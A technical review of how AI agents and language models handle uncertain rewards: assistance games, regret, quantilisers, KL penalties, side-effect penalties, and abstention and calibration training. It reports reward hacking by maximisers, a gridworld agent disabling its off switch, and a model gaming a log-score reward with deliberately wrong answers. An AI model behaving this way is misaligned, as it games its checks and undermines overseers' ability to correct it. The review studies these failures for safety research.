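A robot with several owners has to deal with their disagreements as well as its own uncertainty. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people choose among options and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person has a reason to exaggerate, like the minority of raters who pretended to like answer C. But unlike raters comparing two chatbot answers, these people receive the options they choose, so they have to accept options they like less in order to mislead the robot. The paper examines how far this discourages them.

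Assistance games are hard to solve even with one person, because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn about the reward. Most earlier experiments used small grids and at most about ten possible reward settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant for a Minecraft-like building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, though the researchers could specify the game's rules and range of goals.

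Two papers from July 2026 look for guarantees instead. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a method for exactly solving problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. The method is fast enough to run while the robot works, but it wouldn't cover a robot that needs months to learn its owner's habits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions in which the person and the assistant both learn. Its efficient algorithms achieve, in the long run, at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best joint policy. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

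## How can an agent act cautiously while some costs are unknown?

An agent often has to act before anyone has answered its questions. A self-driving taxi must pick a route tonight even if its designer never worked out how bad it is to wake people who live along the road. Without learning that missing cost, the taxi could plan for several possible reward functions at once, stay close to what human drivers do, or avoid making large changes to the world. But doing nothing also has costs, a very cautious taxi may be useless, and somebody has to decide which option counts as safe.

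### Planning against a list of rewards

Suppose a trip is worth 40 and each minute costs 1. The fast route takes 20 minutes and wakes three people, the middle route takes 24 and wakes one, and the quiet route takes 30 and wakes nobody. The designer lists two possible costs for waking somebody, 0 and 10.

| Option | Return if the cost is 0 | Return if the cost is 10 | Worst return | Worst regret |
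|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 20 | −10 | −10 | 20 |
| Middle route | 16 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Quiet route | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A taxi that plans for the worst return takes the quiet route, and one that minimises its worst regret takes the middle route.

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied the regret rule to agents that take many actions in sequence. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses their model, in which the designer supplies a set of possible rewards instead of one. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's environment.) The agent solves

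min over f of max over g and r of (r·g − r·f).

Here f records how often the agent's policy takes each action in each situation, g does the same for a rival policy, and r is a reward from the set. The worst regret is the result if an opponent sees the agent's policy and then picks the reward and rival that make it look worst. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) states that if the worst regret is δ, no policy can do better than the agent's by more than δ under any reward in the set. For the taxi, δ is 4. That limit also covers every cost between 0 and 10, because the middle route's regret is highest at the ends of the range. Learning the exact cost could therefore improve tonight's trip by at most 4.

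Regrets can be compared only if the candidates share a scale. Here, the price of a minute provides one. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also lets the candidates differ in the effects of the agent's actions. A taxi could then account for uncertainty about how thin the bedroom walls are.

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), Brown, Niekum and Petrik use the candidates' probabilities, which both rules ignore, but give extra weight to bad cases. Their agent maximises

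λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst fraction of candidates).

Suppose the cost of waking somebody is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise zero. The fast route has an average return of 17 and returns −10 in the worst tenth of cases. The middle route averages 15 and returns 6 in the worst tenth, and the quiet route returns 10 in both. If the taxi weights the average by λ and the worst tenth by 1 − λ, it takes the fast route when λ is above 0.89, the quiet route when λ is below 0.44, and the middle route in between.

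Brown and his co-authors report that their method performs better overall than earlier methods that used only the average or only the worst case. But it needs a probability distribution over rewards, and calculating one from people's behaviour usually means solving the planning problem many times. The original version also worked only for a limited number of situations and actions with known effects. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts it to continuous movement and to actions whose effects are unknown.

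### What goes on the list

If the designer adds a third possible cost of 30, the middle route's worst regret rises to 24 while the quiet route's stays at 10, so the taxi switches to the quiet route. Suppose someone then suggests that any driving at night might kill rare toads, at a cost of 60 per trip. With that cost, every route has a negative return, so the taxi stays parked under either rule, however unlikely the toads are. Under Brown and his co-authors' method, a one-in-a-thousand chance of toads would only lower the quiet route's return in the worst tenth from 10 to 9.4.

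The value of zero for staying parked is also an assumption. Adding the possibility that the passenger is in labour, with a cost of 100 for missing the trip, makes the taxi drive again, this time by the middle route. If nobody had thought of sleeping residents or toads, the taxi would have taken the fast route under every rule.

Weighting candidate rewards by probability reduces the influence of unlikely ones, but the probabilities can be wrong. *AISC team report*, a write-up of a 2023 research project, argues that an agent with ideal beliefs about the true reward should maximise the average reward under those beliefs, because they already allow for errors in the written reward. A real agent has only an estimate of the ideal beliefs, so it will again tend to choose actions whose value it overestimates. The report expresses doubt that adding beliefs about the beliefs would help much.

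### Sampling from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent, called a quantiliser, that needs no list of costs. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions humans take, ranks them by the written reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, illustrates the problem of unlisted costs with a program meant to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash.

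Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = (1/q) E_D[c].

The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution. This bound holds for any non-negative cost, including one nobody has thought of.

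Suppose a company has records of 1,000 trips by human drivers. On one trip the driver cut through a park and did 500 units of damage that the written reward ignores. The other trips did no damage, so the average is 0.5. The shortcut was also the fastest trip, so a taxi that maximises speed always takes it and does 500 units of damage per trip. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks one of the 100 fastest trips at random, so its expected damage is 500/100 = 5. That is ten times the human average, the most that the 1/q bound allows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple.

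*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no method has a better guarantee than quantilization when the designer knows only the average hidden cost of the trusted actions. A method that takes some action more than 1/q times as often as people do could exceed quantilization's bound on expected cost, because all the hidden cost might come from that action. An action people never take could have any cost.

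The guarantee depends on how much harm the trusted distribution does. If human drivers do 6 units of unlisted harm per trip, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could do up to 60, which is more than the trip is worth. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Choosing human drivers here amounts to deciding that even ten times the harm they do would be acceptable.

The quantiliser's guarantee also requires that hidden effects are never good. Suppose 90% of human trips bring a hidden benefit of 10, perhaps because the drivers let buses merge, and the fastest 10% each do 90 units of harm. The average hidden effect of human trips is zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks only from the fastest 10%, which are all harmful. Under the general bound Carey gives, 90 is the worst possible average harm for this q when benefits are at most 10 and the human average is zero.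 If the benefits have no upper limit, only copying people exactly has a guarantee.

### How much a quantiliser gives up

If trip times follow a bell curve, the fastest tenth of trips are on average about 1.75 standard deviations faster than the mean, and the fastest of 1,000 is on average about 3.24 faster. A quantiliser with q = 0.1, which picks at random from the fastest tenth, therefore gives up nearly half of the possible improvement. It also limits how often the agent takes rare actions, whether good or bad. If only one driver in 10,000 would make the manoeuvre that avoids a particular crash, this quantiliser makes it at most once in 1,000 times. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that this kind of limit on optimisation sacrifices too much performance for the safety it provides, because it weakens the agent's planning everywhere and not just where a faulty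 reward would do harm.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simple games with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned. In another, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which the player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. For each game, Carey trained agents to copy the human attempts that earned the most faulty reward. He compared them with agents that maximised this reward and with agents that copied all the human attempts.

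The maximisers exploited the faulty reward in every game, and the quantilisers scored better on the true reward. The strictest quantiliser, with q = 0.01, was also clearly better than simply copying everybody for the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game that satisfied the theorem's condition on hidden effects. The theorem also assumes that the agent can sample the trusted actions exactly, but a network trained on a small part of the data may copy them badly. The top tenth of the pinball data was only 38 of 380 games.

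### The bound over many steps

A taxi can apply quantilisation to whole trips, so that the factor of 1/q applies once to the entire trip, or to each manoeuvre, in which case the factor can multiply at every step.

Suppose a crash with a cost of 1,000,000 happens only after six unusual manoeuvres in a row, and human drivers make each with probability 0.1. They make all six with probability one in a million, so their expected cost is 1. If those manoeuvres are the top tenth by reward at each step, a taxi with q = 0.1 makes all six every time, and its expected cost is 1,000,000. To keep its expected cost to 10 times that of human drivers, the taxi would need q = 0.68 at each of six steps, or about 0.98 at each of 100, at which point it would do hardly more than copy human drivers.

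The problem is less serious if each manoeuvre does separate damage and doesn't affect what happens later, because the total damage is then still at most ten times the human total. When manoeuvres do interact, the taxi can sample complete policies instead, as Carey's agents did in effect, but the designer then needs examples of complete trips varied enough to cover the situations the taxi will meet.

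### Staying close to a base model

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons usually use a close relative of quantilisation. They start from a base model, the chatbot as it was before this training, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. If π₀ is the base model and π the new policy, the training maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π, π₀),

where r is the learned reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

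Like a quantiliser, this policy favours high-scoring answers that the base model might have given anyway. But the penalty limits an average over answers, not the increase in any one answer's probability. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a divergence of at most ln 10 (about 2.30). Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the new policy gives it 10% of the time, with the other answers in their old proportions. The divergence is only about 1.06, but the harmful answer is 100,000 times as common. The penalised training produces this policy if the faulty reward for the harmful answer is about 11.6β higher than for the others.

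A developer can get a similar bound back by limiting the range of the rewards. If no two answers differ in reward by more than M, training makes no answer more than exp(M/β) times as common as it was in the base model. Keeping M below 2.3β keeps this factor below 10, but it also limits the extra reward for a really good answer. The base model also has to be safe already, and a developer may be training it because some of its common answers are bad.

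Training can also limit how far ahead the agent is rewarded for planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and instead uses an overseer's approval of each step. It cites 2025 experiments by Farquhar and others in which this training kept language-model agents from learning to exploit a reward over several steps. The agent can still plan well within the horizon, but it can only be as far-sighted as the overseer.

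### Penalising side effects

A designer who can't list every harm might penalise large changes in general. The usual difficulty is to define a large change without deciding what matters. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure it by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The agent's reward becomes

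R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the written reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and his co-authors generate the auxiliary goals at random. They reason that breaking a machine makes many goals that involve it harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer forgot to write down. If the agent can still pursue other goals, the designer can still correct the reward later.

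Suppose a robot can reach its target by a short route, worth 1, that permanently traps a crate in a corner. A longer route, worth 0.9, pushes the crate to the side. If the robot did nothing, it could earn 10, 8 and 6 for three auxiliary goals. With the crate in the corner, it could earn 4, 8 and 0, so the penalty before weighting is 12/24 = 0.5. With the crate to the side, it could earn 10, 7 and 6, for a penalty of 1/24, or about 0.04. If the penalty weight λ is 0.67, subtracting the weighted penalty leaves the short route worth 0.67 and the long one 0.87, so the robot takes the long route.

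Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at which situations the agent can still reach. Let V(x, y) be 1 if the agent can reach y from x at once, lower if it takes longer, and 0 if it never can. Relative reachability is

(1/N) Σ_y max(V(baseline, y) − V(now, y), 0),

an average over all N situations. An earlier kind of penalty measured only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase was as bad as breaking a hundred. This one grows with each option lost. Attainable utility can reproduce it, under certain conditions, by using one auxiliary goal for reaching each situation and counting only losses.

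### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline turned out to matter more than the choice between the two measures. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to keep everything as it was. Krakovna and colleagues describe such an agent taking a dish off the conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant so that a hungry customer can't eat it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt has a reason to put the vase back afterwards. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact.

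An agent can act cautiously by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed damage, it also predicts what would happen if it took no further action after either choice.

Turner and his co-authors tested this on gridworlds, which are small maps of squares. A pass means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| What the agent should do | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
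|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid pushing a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Leave its off switch working | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Save a vase and not put it back | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Let a pallet reach a worker | Pass | Pass | Pass |

This version of relative reachability used the baseline in which the agent never acts and penalised only losses of ability. An agent that disables its off switch gains ability, so this penalty doesn't discourage it. Turner and his co-authors expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the better baseline and also penalised gains. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its world, but a version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test.

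### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move or die. The agent earns a reward for building or removing some patterns and may destroy fragile green ones on the way. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal produced by a network that compressed each view of the game into one number. The table compares the results with those of the same training algorithm without a penalty.

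| Task | Reward | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The attainable utility agent did less damage in every task, without always losing reward. The size of the benefit is less certain. In a second set of runs on the first task, the agent did a little over half of the ordinary damage instead of 28%, and the results varied with the randomly generated levels. The agents were also tested on the same levels they had trained on. An agent penalized for every changed cell did less damage than the attainable utility agent in two of the tasks, but it earned less reward. In the task where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

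Later researchers have changed both parts of the penalty. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safety agent to guide agents in several tasks, using SafeLife's own measurements of side effects. Somebody must therefore define the side effects first, a step that attainable utility was meant to avoid. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers. It also adjusts λ after each action so that the long-run rate of harmful actions approaches a chosen target.

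### When doing nothing is dangerous

Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes that the agent always has a baseline action that does no harm. This assumption fails for a car on a winding road if the baseline is to stop steering, because the car would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car compared with this baseline would face no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would spill it too.

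Attainable utility can do worse here, because it penalises gains as well as losses. If the car could earn 2 across its auxiliary goals after letting go of the wheel, and 24 after steering, the penalty for steering would be 22/2 = 11 before weighting. The designer could instead make "follow the road" the baseline. That is sensible for a car, but it relies on a judgement about what cars should do, and a different machine would need a different baseline.

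The penalty also depends on what the agent can do, which isn't always what people care about. The taxi that wakes three people can still reach every street in town afterwards, so it may get no penalty. But an agent that wipes out a disease makes many situations permanently unreachable, and relative reachability counts each of them as a loss. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving situations different weights, perhaps learned from people. The designer would then again have to find out what people value, though perhaps only roughly.

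Setting λ involves a similar choice. In the gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, and in SafeLife the agent stopped moving when the penalty was too strong. Turner and his co-authors suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than starting low, but a useful agent may still do harm. In one of Overman and Bayati's text-based games, an agent with no penalty averaged 54 points and broke ethical rules in 21.5% of its moves. With a target of 5%, it broke them in 6.2% and averaged 39.5 points, only slightly more than the 35 it earned by always making the safest move. With a target of 15%, it lost no points. The 2020 SafeLife paper warns that when a penalty does reduce performance, developers may weaken it to stay ahead of competitors.

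## How should language models be rewarded when the cost of a wrong answer varies?

A language model can nearly always say "I don't know" instead of risking a wrong answer. How often it should do so depends on how much harm a wrong answer could cause. A wrong answer in a pub quiz loses a point, while a wrong drug dose can kill somebody. Developers usually train and test models with a reward that ignores this difference. A correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0.

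### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guess scores 1/365 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They use this to explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods.

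The falsehoods start earlier, when developers train a model to predict text. This training uses the log score, which makes the model's probabilities roughly calibrated. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it may spread its probabilities over all 365 dates, and the date it generates will almost always be wrong. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it is a good estimate of how many facts the text left out.

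Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Right-or-wrong grading gives developers little reason to teach models to abstain. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6.

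Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini is better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 times the benefit of a correct one.

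### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each test question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explain that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

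which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The target is the threshold c again, with answering in place of treating the patient.

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for an answer with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 article.

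Some school examinations have long taken points away for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues extend this practice by telling the model the penalty, and by doing so in mainstream benchmarks instead of special tests for hallucination. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model is best for some users and a bold one for others, but when it is stated, one model can be best at every penalty by changing how often it abstains. The tester then doesn't need to know the true cost of an error and can use even an arbitrary penalty to check whether the model can adjust.

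The 2026 experiments use an equivalent version, in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a mistake earns 0. Both versions lead to the same decision on any one question, but they weight questions differently in an average. At a target of 0.9, a correct answer scores 10 points more than a mistake in the penalty version and 1 point more in the 2026 version. A developer who trains on a mixture of targets therefore has to decide how much the high-stakes questions should count, even after stating every target.

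### Do models change their answers?

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not reliably make it abstain when it should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time, and a higher penalty hardly changed either figure. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers every question and is wrong 10% of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question, whereas it would lose nothing by always abstaining.

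A low rate of abstention can be the right response to the scoring. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) also tells models the points for each response, and some of its settings favour guessing. In one, a correct answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1. If refusing earns 0, even a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, so a model should never refuse.

Newer models respond more to the target. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the target rose. The table shows average scores with 1 point deducted per mistake. The last column gives scores when the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

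| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, but when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four still had negative scores without the check and would have done better by never answering. The contrast with Mohamadi and colleagues' results may be due to the newer models or to the questions, since a model may detect a missing obscure fact more easily than a flaw in its own reasoning.

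The consistency check also shows how grading affects which methods developers adopt. Without a stated penalty, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions, but lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who judged it by accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalty stated, the check raised all four scores at every target. At a target of zero, though, the improvement comes from a different procedure, in which the model always answers and uses the second attempt to pick the better of two answers.

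### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a mistake. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties from 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

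With a penalty of 20 for wrong answers, the model learned to abstain on everything. This is probably because it began well below the 95% confidence needed for answering to have a higher average reward than abstaining, and a model that never answers gets no reward for improving. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

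The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. The scores below are per 100 questions and are calculated from the shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score if a mistake costs 0 | Score if it costs 1 | Score if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
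| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the mistakes and lost only one correct answer in 100, a good trade-off for almost any user. The penalty of 10 gave up 25 more correct answers to avoid 3.5 mistakes, which only a user with high stakes would want.

A developer who doesn't know who the users will be would prefer one model that adjusts to whatever penalty the user states. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model by varying the stated penalty at random. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the models trained for each penalty. One advantage of keeping several models is that a question can go to the most cautious model first and pass to a less cautious one whenever a model abstains. On the logic puzzles, this gave 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 attempts per question.

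### Rewarding stated confidence

The alternative is to have the model give an answer together with a confidence q, and let each user decide whether q is high enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models on the reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty:

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. The expected reward is then p minus the expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time gets an average reward of 0.64 if it states 80% confidence and 0.60 if it states 100%.

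The Brier penalty alone would not work, because a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model that way, it produced empty or trivial answers and its accuracy fell to zero.

Damani and colleagues' reward weights all confidence targets equally, just as the Brier score weights users with every threshold equally. Multiplying the scores for target t by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. If each user accepts the answer when the stated confidence q is above their target, and the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is q − q²/2 for a correct answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the approach to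 rewards for correctness that vary with the stated confidence. It characterises a class of rewards that resist gaming, using a reward derived from Kalai and colleagues' targets.

### What goes wrong with the log score

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than an honest one. An honest answer with probability p = 0.5 of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0. The honest answer is better only when p is above about 65%. Raising the reward for correctness from 1 to 5 lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward removes the problem, because the log score's penalty has no upper limit.

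Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next. The instructions allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with zero confidence. A model trained with the log score did so almost every time, while one trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. The log score did not cause this behavior on ordinary questions, perhaps because the model rarely tried deliberately wrong answers during training and so never learned that they were rewarded.

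*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using the reward to train only the confidence number that the model gives after its answer. The model therefore can't gain by deliberately giving a worse answer, but it doesn't learn to give better answers either. The reward is the log score, with a limit on how close the confidence can get to 0 or 1 so that no single mistake has an infinite penalty.

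### Does calibration survive on new questions?

Damani and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

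| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
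| Correctness and log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. A version trained on mathematics had the same accuracy as the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, about 73%, and a calibration error of 0.10 instead of 0.26. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence helped much less, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

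On new tasks, the error of 0.21 is less than half that of right-or-wrong training, but it is still too large for a cautious user. If a model states 95% confidence but is right only 74% of the time, a user with a target of 0.9 would accept its answers and lose an average of about 1.6 points on each. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could give contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the reward lowered the error on new tasks from 0.29 to 0.17. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on models of that larger size.

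It is hard to say which kind of training is better, because each team found its own method ahead on the measure it cared about. Damani and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA for a model trained to abstain, but they had to forbid abstention to measure it. Mohamadi and colleagues report that their models received more reward than a model trained on stated confidence whenever mistakes were penalized, especially when the penalty was high. The Brier reward weights all targets evenly, which may explain part of that result. A penalty of 10 corresponds to a target of 0.91, and only 9% of the Brier reward's weight lies above that target. A developer who knows the penalty should probably train for it, while one with many different users has more reason to train stated confidence and check it on each user's own questions.

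### When the user doesn't state a cost

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues conceded that people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so the model has to infer the stakes. Their examples include a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, and a made-up capacity limit for a lift, which could do a lot, particularly if it is too high. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer. That ranking is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

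A company can set a confidence target for its own product, such as 0.95 for a hospital's chatbot or 0.3 for a quiz game. This works when the questions in one product have similar stakes, but it treats all wrong answers alike. If a model is 60% sure that a dose is 10 mg, the doctor needs to know whether the other 40% is on 9 mg or 100 mg, and a single confidence number doesn't show which.

### Answers with many claims

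Long answers need a different rule. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of being entirely true. If one false claim makes the whole answer wrong, a model with a target of 0.5 should refuse to write it, though the user would rather have the biography without its most doubtful claims.

Scoring each claim separately would encourage the model to leave out claims whose probability is below t, but it would also reward the model for adding obvious ones. At a target of 0.9, a claim that is 99% certain adds 0.9 points on average, even if it is of no use to the reader. The reward would therefore also need a measure of usefulness, and someone would have to decide how to weigh that against errors. Bani-Harouni and colleagues take a step towards separate scoring by using questions with several correct answers and having the model give a confidence for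 each answer.

Long answers are also harder to grade. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes accept wrong answers. A judge that accepted half of the wrong answers would lower the effective target from 0.9 to 0.8, and a model trained on its grades would learn how likely the judge is to approve an answer.

### Acting on a stated confidence

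An agent might say it is 70% sure that a backup exists and then delete the original files. Its confidence may be perfectly calibrated, but the reward in these experiments depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, not on what the agent does next. A trained model's output can also fail to match its reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, one of Damani and colleagues' models often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the space for its final answer.

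The experiments used questions with a checkable answer, so they don't show whether a model that reports doubt will also act with more care. To make the agent check for a backup first, its developer would have to penalize lost files in the reward for the whole task, or have other software block deletions when the agent's confidence is below a set level. People may not act on the stated confidence either. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated zero confidence, and that some users would ignore the warning.

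### What developers compete on

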